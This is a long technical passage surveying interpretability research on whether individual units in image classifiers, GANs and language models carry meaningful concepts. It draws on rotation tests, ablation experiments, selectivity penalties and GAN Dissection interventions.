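Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument in *Contravariance Theory*. They assume that in two successive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts network A's activations into network B's. Although such a map could mix the units in any way, they prove that every unit of A that the task uses must match a single unit of B, up to a change of scale. For ReLU, the proof relies on the kink in a unit's effect on the next layer, where the slope changes as the unit's summed input crosses zero. The map between the networks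 can't remove this kink, so B must have one for the same inputs, and B can produce a kink only where one of its own units crosses zero.

If no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ such units in a layer, and A has $d$ units there, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of A's units have a match in B. For example, if the task requires 192 of 256 units, at least three quarters of them have a match. The guarantee is weaker when a layer has many more units than the task requires. Real networks almost never meet the assumption exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions.

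### The effect of batch normalisation

Functions that act on single units don't always produce the same number of interpretable units. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, the network had many fewer detectors, although its accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent. The random starting weights probably didn't cause the drop in detectors, since they made little difference in other runs.

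"Network Dissection" suggests that batch normalisation makes the axes easier to rotate during training because it "whitens" the activations. Strict whitening removes the correlations between units and gives every direction the same variance, so no direction stands out by its scale. This might affect interpretability much as a random rotation does.

There are reasons to doubt this. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit separately, so it doesn't remove the correlations between units. The ReLU functions still act along the original axes, so the basis should remain privileged. ResNet and DenseNet, the two architectures with the most unique detectors, also use batch normalisation, although they have many more units than AlexNet. A better test would search for a rotation of the normalised layer that brings the missing labels back. If one exists, the concepts are still present along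 other directions; otherwise, batch normalisation probably changed what the layer represents.

### Do different networks settle on the same axes?

More recent tests check whether the same axes recur in systems that developed separately, which doesn't require a list of concepts. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers match each unit in one system to the unit in another whose responses correlate most strongly with its own, then measure the pair's correlation on new inputs. They then rotate the axes of one system and repeat the matching. If the axes are arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference to the correlations.

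Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, compared axes across brains and convolutional networks. They found consistent axes across individual people, across networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brain systems and networks that process the same sense. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring. Biological importance might explain why a brain favours faces or food, but it doesn't explain shared axes in networks trained on pictures.

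De Varda and colleagues point out that recurrence is different from interpretability. An axis might recur in every network even if people have no word for what it represents. These results strengthen the case that units are special, but they don't show that their labels are correct.

### Random directions and best directions

The rotation test compares units only with random axes, so a unit can do well on it without being the best direction for its concept. Suppose a layer of 256 units represents lamps along a direction that combines $n$ units equally. The cosine of the angle between this direction and any one of those units is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is 0.71 for two units and 0.33 for nine, both higher than the cosine of about 0.19 that the closest of the 256 axes typically has in a randomly rotated layer.

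So even if every feature used nine units, and no unit represented a feature on its own, the original axes would still be closer to the features than random axes would. Cosines don't translate directly into IoU scores, but the example shows why the rotation test can't establish that each concept has its own unit. Bau and colleagues expected concepts often to align with combinations of units, as Agrawal and colleagues had found in 2014, but chose to measure only how well single units match concepts.

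De Varda and colleagues ran a stricter test on 12 language models, comparing the units with the best possible axes. They used the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output. The average correlation with matched units in another model was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference that appeared in all 12 comparisons. They then optimised the rotation for the highest match and tested it on new inputs. The optimised axes matched other models and linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, much better than the original axes did, and matched brain scans somewhat better. One rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so the advantage doesn't come from choosing new axes for every task.

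Vision networks seem to do better by this standard. According to de Varda and colleagues, Khosla's 2026 journal article found that the original axes of convolutional networks and of the sensory cortex are much closer to the best rotation. This makes sense for convolutional networks because ReLU acts directly on their units, while no such function acts on single axes of the residual stream. I think this is better evidence than the 80 percent fall for studying vision networks unit by unit, because the standard is much higher. But it concerns agreement between systems, and the equivalent comparison for concepts is between a unit and a direction learned from labelled images of each concept, as in the 2018 method Net2Vec.

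Even if every labelled unit were the best direction for its concept, many features might have no unit of their own. The scene-trained AlexNet has units for 40 kinds of object, while Broden contains 584. The network may ignore most of the other kinds, or it may represent some of them along directions that combine several units. The rotation test can't distinguish these cases, because it counts only concepts that match an axis. And if a layer represents more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition, some features must lie between the axes.

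## Does a classifier depend on the units that carry labels?

A label shows only that a unit's activations correlate with something in the image. A unit could activate reliably on lamps while later layers give its output almost no weight. To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers ablate it and check how the network's predictions change. In 2018, two groups did this and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because one measured overall accuracy and the other measured accuracy for each class.

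### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network can least afford to lose. They used a measure adapted from neuroscience, called class selectivity. For each class, it takes the unit's mean activation over the test images, averaging over all positions if the unit has an activation map. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these class means and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, then

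$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit with a mean response of 3 to its top class and 1 to the rest scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

Class selectivity is different from a match with a concept. A unit that responds equally to the six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and never to the four kinds of vehicle would be a very clean animal detector, but its class selectivity would be only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't measured selectivity for features, so their results might not apply to feature selectivity.

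They removed units from three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

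Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and that highly selective units might even harm a network. They warned that methods based on studying such units, or on finding the images that excite them most, "may be misleading". This challenged much of the earlier work on single units.

They also found that batch normalisation lowers class selectivity but increases how much information single units carry about the classes. This may help to explain why Bau and colleagues found fewer detectors in a network with batch normalisation, since each unit there carries some information about several classes.

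### Measuring the damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result for overall accuracy but argued that most of the damage is hard to see in an average over all classes. Their AlexNet distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, so if one class loses 23 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose nothing, overall accuracy falls by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

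The main example is a unit in the fifth layer that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

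Almost any disturbance of the network will lower accuracy on at least one of the 365 classes, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the rotated axes to zero and rotated back. The worst-hit class typically lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit, both in AlexNet and in an 18-layer ResNet. Single classes therefore depend more on units than on random directions. But as with the labels, this doesn't show that units are the best directions to remove.

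They also removed groups of units, one unit at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 percent, and removing ten lowered it by over 40 percent. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Selectivity also looks more useful for predicting the damage from removing a unit when that damage is measured on the worst-hit class instead of on overall accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class. A unit's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted this damage, but less well, perhaps because an object such as a bed helps to identify many kinds of scene.

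Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, reported a weak relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units are critical for a class, but many are unimportant. They also noted that one of the best predictors of a unit's importance is the total size of its weights, which has nothing to do with what the unit responds to.

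I think a less prominent result in the Zhou paper is more informative for judging labels. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the AlexNet from different random starting weights. Using units from three copies, they fitted a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On the other two copies, it predicted the right class for 38.7 percent of the units, out of 365 possible classes. Predictions from class selectivity were about as accurate, at 38.1 percent. So the concepts a unit matches are some evidence of what the network uses it for, although the prediction is wrong more often than right.

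Later studies found similar effects in other kinds of model. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing neurons associated with one culture made answers about that culture worse but had little effect on answers about others. Removing random neurons changed little. But in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of sound, removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz improved the recognition of country and pop.

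### The ski resort experiment

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) looked at larger groups of units in the scene-trained VGG-16. Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn, without retraining, and ranked them by how much each removal reduced the network's ability to distinguish one class from all the others. They used training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups, so that quirks of the test images couldn't affect the ranking.

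For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the results of removing groups of units:

| Units kept | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
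| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy understates the effect of removing units. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4 percent means that it recognises about 63 percent of ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognises about 28 percent with four units removed and 7 percent with 20 removed.

The other classes behave similarly. On average, a class's balanced accuracy fell to 53.0 percent when Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units most important to it, but fell by only 3.6 percent when they kept just those 20. A class therefore gets most of its accuracy from a small part of the layer. Removing the least important units can even improve a class's accuracy.

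But they chose the 20 units by how much damage removing them does, without using their labels, so the result would have been the same if none had matched a concept. A comparison across the whole layer does connect importance to labels. Units that rank among the four most important for many classes tend to have a higher IoU with their concept than units important to one class or none. This makes sense for objects such as trees and beds, which appear in many kinds of scene. The comparison also suggests that class selectivity is a poor way to find the best-labelled units, since it favours units that respond to a single class.

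Bau and colleagues then used the ranking to study adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm changes an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while units for beds, heads and sofas became active in places where the image showed none of these. Across more than 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and to the attack's target class.

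This is a useful check on the ranking, because the attack was not designed around it. But the result isn't very surprising, since an attack has to change units that influence the answer. It also shows that the labels are reliable only for ordinary images, because a bed unit that becomes active on a picture of a ski slope isn't detecting a bed.

### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation has a basic limitation, which is that the network was trained with the unit in place. Removing a unit can show that the network now depends on it, but not that the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training itself. They added class selectivity to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

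$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean selectivity of the units, averaged first within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. The mean excludes the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify images.

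In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty on selectivity, and it fell when selectivity was much lower. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In a network like VGG-16, cutting it by a factor of ten lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. Rewarding selectivity made every network less accurate.

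Leavitt and Morcos concluded that networks don't need class-selective units to classify images well, and that ordinary training can produce more selectivity than is useful. Their results are much stronger evidence for that particular claim than ablation is.

The penalty could move a network's selectivity from single units to combinations of them, as a rotation would, without reducing it. To check for this, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Overall, these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, they stayed about as selective as before. This exception matters because object detectors are most common in the last convolutional layers, where the penalty may mostly have spread the same information over more units.

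In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, followed a 50-layer ResNet through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training clearly reduced the network's final accuracy, but starting the same penalty after the first pass made little difference. Selective units therefore seem to help in these layers only briefly, and the ones in the finished network may be left over from that period. Even so, when Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after the first few passes, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more passes. They suspect that a network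 is so close to linear at the start that all its layers can learn the same crude shortcuts, but they haven't shown why this helps later learning.

They also removed units from the trained network in order of selectivity. In the early and middle layers, this did less damage than removing units at random, which agrees with the 2018 result, but in the last group of layers it did more. So the evidence that the network doesn't depend on selective units is strongest in the layers with the fewest object detectors.

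### Why removing one unit can be misleading

Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers. One possible reason for the difference is that they tested single units, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more units together. Removing one unit at a time can miss information that several units share.

Suppose two units each output 1 when there is a lamp in the image, and the next layer detects a lamp if their sum is at least 0.5. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still brings the sum to 1, so each unit has an importance of zero by itself. But removing both stops the network from detecting lamps. Something like this is likely in ResNet, where many units share the label "airplane".

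Meyes, Lu and colleagues found a real example in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). A small network for handwritten digits still classified some examples of one digit correctly after losing either of two units alone, but it misclassified more than half of those examples after losing both. Amjad, Liu and Geiger also compared single with cumulative removal in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). According to Leavitt and Morcos, the single removals in that paper agreed with the 2018 result, but the cumulative removals suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

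How much a class depends on one unit is partly a result of how the network is trained, not only of what the task requires. When Zhou and colleagues trained their AlexNet with dropout on the fifth layer, so that half of its units were off at any moment, removing any one of those units after training did far less damage. Fewer of them matched a concept, and the network's accuracy was 2 percent lower. Removing units from the fourth layer, which had no dropout, did more damage than it did without the fifth-layer dropout.

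### Used, needed and correctly labelled

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three independent claims about a unit: that the network uses it, that any network doing the task needs a unit like it, and that it represents the concept in its label.

The ablation results are good evidence that particular networks use particular units, at least for some classes. They are compatible with the finding that networks need little class selectivity. One network can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms, while another, trained differently, can recognise them just as well by combining many less selective units.

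Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. In larger models, these shared neurons are more numerous and more selective, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Their number grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has only about five times as many shared ones. This suggests that training tends to produce certain selective units. It doesn't show that every network needs them, because a network prevented from forming them might still reach another solution.

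Neither removing units nor retraining the network tests the label directly. If a unit labelled "bed" actually responds to any large, pale, flat surface, removing it could reduce accuracy on bedrooms as much as removing a real bed detector would. A unit can also have an accurate label without being useful for the task.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, give a clear example of the latter. They studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which suffer from a grainy noise called speckle. They found 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, but setting these to the activations they would have had on a clean version of the image made the reconstruction slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on the reconstruction, recovered 44.1 percent of the quality lost to speckle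 on new scenes. When they kept the speckle neurons at their noisy values, 96.5 percent of this gain remained. The label "speckle" therefore describes what the 36 neurons respond to fairly well, but is little help in choosing which neurons to repair.

A better test would use the label to predict what removing the unit will do. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of units selective for curves. If the network depends on these units, removing them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective units should lower it more. They would then remove the direction that represents curves across many units. If that lowers accuracy more, the network depends more on the combination than on any one unit. Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to the first part of this test when they used a unit's concepts to predict which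 class would lose the most accuracy, but they didn't attempt the second part.

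## What did dissecting image generators add?

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether units in an image generator cause the objects they match to appear. Researchers can switch off a unit labelled "bed", for example, and see whether the bed disappears from the image. In a classifier they can test that label only indirectly, by removing the unit and checking which scene categories the network gets wrong.

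A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs, whose objects are not labelled, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Most of the experiments use Progressive GAN, which learns to make small images before larger ones. Its generator passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce an image of 256 by 256 pixels. The activation maps grow along the way, for example from 8 by 8 values in the fourth layer, which has 512 units, to 16 by 16 in the fifth.

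Unlike a classifier's units, which respond to an existing image, a generator's units are active before the image exists. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* gives the example of a unit that is active where a lampshade is about to appear. The unit can't be detecting the lampshade, because the later layers haven't drawn it yet. It might help produce the lampshade, or it might only correlate with it while other units produce it. Switching the unit on or off can show which is true.

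### Matching units to generated objects

GAN Dissection first scores units by IoU, much as Network Dissection does, using a segmentation model to mark the objects in the generated images.

The main difference is the threshold. Instead of using one threshold per unit, GAN Dissection chooses one for each pair of unit $u$ and concept $c$:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x))}.$$

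Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged activation map and $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels of image $x$ that show the concept. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the unit's mask reduces uncertainty about where the concept is. The joint entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the mask and the concept's location together. The information quality ratio, $I/H$, is 0 if the mask and the concept are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

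This threshold allows large masks for large objects, so scores can be much higher than in Network Dissection. One unit in a dining room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one in a living room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. We can't conclude from these numbers that generators have cleaner units than classifiers.

Bau and colleagues count a match if the IoU exceeds 0.05 and the mask is right about more than 75 percent of the pixels. This is a weak requirement for large objects, because even an unrelated mask can pass. If a mask and a concept each cover 10 percent of the pixels and are unrelated, they overlap on 1 percent and together cover 19 percent, so the IoU is 0.053 and the mask is right about 82 percent of the pixels. The table unit is far above this level, but a score of 0.06 for "wall" would be very weak evidence that a unit detects walls.

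Units that match objects are most common in the middle of the generator. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost none, though two units tended to match ceilings. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. In the 2020 study's kitchen generator, the fifth layer matched the largest number of different objects and parts, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. Classifiers have most of their object units in the last convolutional layers, whereas a generator's later layers have to turn objects into pixels.

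The concepts that a generator's units match depend on its training photographs. Kitchen generators have units for stoves and cabinets, and a conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. The matches also depend on the GAN's design. Letting the discriminator use statistics on the variety within each batch of images increased the number of different concepts matched by more than 40 percent. Rescaling the activations at each position then increased the number of matching units by 19 percent.

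To check the labels, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the top images of all 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these units, and raters accepted 149 of those labels (about 97 percent). The method used the same word as the people for 104 units, and most of its other labels were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa".

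This result looks better than the equivalent check on AlexNet, but it has the same weaknesses. It leaves out the 311 units for which people didn't agree on a word, and the raters saw only the top 20 images. For one of the five rejected labels, people had written "sofa", while the method gave "ceiling" because the unit matched mostly ceilings over a sample of 1,000 images, so the automatic label may well be the better one. In other cases the segmentation model had no suitable word, for example for a unit that produces the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture.

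The segmentation model can also mislabel unrealistic images. It detected "sky" and "ground" in distorted pictures from an older bedroom generator. Bau and colleagues removed these false labels by excluding the units that were most active on unrealistic images.

Dissection can't find concepts that a generator never produces. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in 10,000 generated images with those in real photographs. A generator of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. When they searched for an image it could make that matched a photograph with a large human figure, the closest match they found lacked the figure. The generator can therefore make convincing churches without representing everything in its training photographs.

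### Switching sets of units off and on

The second phase tests whether units cause the objects they match. Take a set of units $U$ and a set of positions $P$ in their activation maps. Setting the units to zero at those positions gives an ablated image, $x_a$. Setting them to high values, $k$, gives an image with the units inserted, $x_i$. For each unit, $k$ is its average activation in places where the object appears. The average causal effect (ACE) of the units on concept $c$ is

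$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}$ is an average over random latent vectors $z$ and positions. To make rare and common objects comparable, Bau and colleagues divide the ACE by how often the object normally appears. Suppose trees normally cover 10 percent of the positions, 25 percent with the units on and 4 percent with them off. The difference is 21 percentage points, so the normalised ACE is 2.1. Turning the units on accounts for 15 of those 21 points, and a set of units could score well even if turning them off had little effect.

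They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for the set with the largest effect. But there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test. Instead, they gave each unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by $1 - \alpha_u$, and partial insertion moves the activation a fraction $\alpha_u$ of the way towards $k$. The image then changes gradually with the weights, and gradient descent can improve them in small steps:

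$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2\right).$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$, to keep the set of units small. The search starts with weights proportional to each unit's IoU with the concept. When it ends, only the 20 units with the largest weights are kept.

### Which objects can be removed or added

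In a generator of conference room images, removing 20 units erased most of the people, and removing other sets of 20 erased most of the curtains or windows. The same method made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely erased them. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the effect of removing an object's units depends on how optional the object is in the scene. A conference room may or may not have curtains, but it nearly always has chairs. A simpler explanation is that only 20 units were removed for each object, and some objects may depend on many more. In the living-room generator, 65 units in a single layer match sofas. Removing more chair units, while checking that the rest of the room stays intact, would help to decide between the two explanations.

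The 2020 study tested a generator of church images and skipped the search, choosing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Removing them cut tree pixels by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images, while buildings and other objects stayed the same. This is good evidence for the labels, since the label alone was enough to choose units with the right effect. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these 20 units can't be all that the generator uses to draw trees.

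Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The study takes this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building. I don't find that convincing, because the later layers might only fill the gap with whatever fits the surroundings. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) removed a group of eye-producing units from a face generator, and skin appeared in place of the eyes, though the generator presumably hadn't computed any skin behind them.

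Bau and colleagues also activated 20 door units at single positions in church images. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, direction and style suited the wall. It worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations produced no door. The change made at layer 4 grew through the later layers, peaking at layer 12, and by layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They couldn't explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky. The experiment does show that "door" describes what these units contribute in a suitable place, and that their effect depends on the activity of other units.

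The same interventions led to a painting program in which each brush adds or erases an object by changing 20 units. For example, a user can paint a dome onto a church, and the generator produces the pixels. Later work changed a generator's weights, so that the edit applies to every image it generates.

### Units that produce faults

Generators sometimes produce visible faults, called artifacts, such as stains and distorted patches. Bau and colleagues took about ten minutes to look at the top ten images for each of the 512 units in the fourth layer and pick out 20 units whose images had noticeable faults.

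The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. Removing these 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for random removals.

This is a large improvement, but they measured FID on 10,000 images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the gain for ordinary images is probably much smaller. They also tried to find faulty units automatically by generating the images that most activate each unit and computing their FID. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 that people had picked.

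Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found that a bad FID can be misleading. One unit with the fifth-worst score in a church generator was most active on churches that looked natural. They instead labelled 2,000 images as normal or faulty, trained a classifier on them and used it to locate the faulty regions. They then chose the units whose activation maps overlapped most with these regions. This is Network Dissection with "fault" as the concept. They compared the methods on 1,000 faulty images from each of three generators:

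| Images | FID, churches | FID, faces | FID, bedrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty, uncorrected | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap with faults removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Such units weakened over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

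On faces, removing the units with the worst FID made the images worse, and even the best method helped only a little. Each kind of fault also involved several units. To repair a texture fault in churches, Tousi and colleagues had to pick 15 units by hand, and removing more units to cover more faults damaged trees and buildings. Weakening units in several layers worked better, but raters still found faults in about half of the corrected images. On some faces, the method removed the person's glasses along with the fault.

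A fault may also come from only some positions in a unit's activation map. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, looked at each position separately. In a face generator, they zeroed the positions that were active in at most 30 percent of images. Doing this in three early layers lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6, without any labels for faults. Removing random positions in the same layers raised it to 178.0. A unit can therefore be harmless in most places and cause a fault where it is rarely active. These rare activations also produce some of the variety in the images, and a stricter cut-off left only the basic features of each face.

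### Windows without the window unit

The clearest evidence against "one unit, one object" in a generator comes from unit 314 of the kitchen generator, which matches parts of windows. The 2020 study compared 800 generated images in which windows cover more than 5 percent of the area with 800 others. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated the two groups with 78.2 percent accuracy. But many images with large windows didn't activate the unit at all, so other units must be able to produce windows too.

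In StyleGAN2, a later generator, changing a single unit rarely has a meaningful effect, which Broad and colleagues attribute to redundancy. They therefore grouped units whose activation maps have similar shapes and changed each group together. When they removed one group from a church generator, only a small piece of roof disappeared, but when they multiplied the group's activations by five, the trees in front of the church vanished and the building changed shape.

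They conclude that we can't learn what units do from ablation alone. That seems right, but multiplying activations to five times their usual size may push them far outside the range the later layers received in training, so the result may be weak evidence of what the group normally does. GAN Dissection partly avoids this problem by setting units to the average level they have where the object appears.

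### Single channels or directions in StyleGAN

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 give researchers another way to compare units with directions. A small network converts the random latent vector $z$ into another 512-number vector, $w$. Each layer uses $w$ to compute one style parameter per channel, which scales that channel over the whole image. Changing $w$ can therefore affect every channel, while changing a style parameter directly affects only one.

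In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) looked for useful directions in $w$. They sampled a million values of $w$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Moving $w$ along one of these directions edits the image. The method needs no labels, but a person has to look at the edited images and name the directions.

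Some components have clear effects. In a cat generator, varying the first eight changed the pose and camera angle but left the cat's appearance roughly the same, while varying eight random directions changed almost nothing. Other components mix several properties. In a face generator, the second component changes both head rotation and apparent gender, but applying it to only the first three layers rotates the head with less change in apparent gender.

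Other edits still changed more than one thing at once. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, perhaps because car advertisements look that way. The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the image, as it did with doors in the sky. For example, the "wrinkles" direction ages an adult's face but has no significant effect on a child's.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the style parameters themselves. They used classifiers to detect 31 attributes, such as smiling or grey hair, in generated faces. They then scored each set of numbers on disentanglement, which is high if each number affects at most one attribute, and completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on at most one number:

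| Numbers | Disentanglement | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent vector $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate vector $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 |

To find the channel for an attribute, they compared the style parameters of faces that have it with the average over all faces. Between 10 and 30 examples were usually enough. They could control 16 of 26 attributes with a single channel. Ear visibility, ear shape and the presence of an earring each had a separate channel. For the other ten, including "young" and "chubby", they found no single channel that worked cleanly.

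They also compared their edits of gender, grey hair and lipstick with edits along directions in $w$. For the same change in the target attribute, editing single channels changed other attributes less than moving along directions from GANSpace or from InterFaceGAN, which learns its directions from labelled images.

These results are good evidence that a single channel can control one part of an image, but mainly for faces. In the face generator, 30.9 percent of the channels that control activation maps consistently affected one region of the image, compared with 15.3 percent for cars and 7.8 percent for bedrooms. The portraits are also aligned, which may make it easier for one channel to control one part of the face.

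The comparison with directions isn't quite fair either, because GANSpace selects directions by how much $w$ varies along them, without regard to any attribute, and a change in $w$ can affect every layer. A harder test would compare the best single channel with the best combination of a few style channels. Wu and colleagues left such combinations to future work.

Researchers still use the method. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) applied it to find channels for single facial movements in monkeys, such as opening the mouth.

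### From GANs to diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. The same units act at every step, so it's harder to tell what each one contributes to the finished image. According to *LatentGandr* (2026), diffusion models produce better images than GANs, but their latent directions correspond less well to meaningful properties. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) tries to transfer the controls found in GANs to diffusion models.

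Ablation also works on the newer models. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that zeroing a small set of top-ranked channels badly damages the images from five recent models, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked channels has little effect. This shows that some channels matter much more than others, but it doesn't show that they stand for particular objects.

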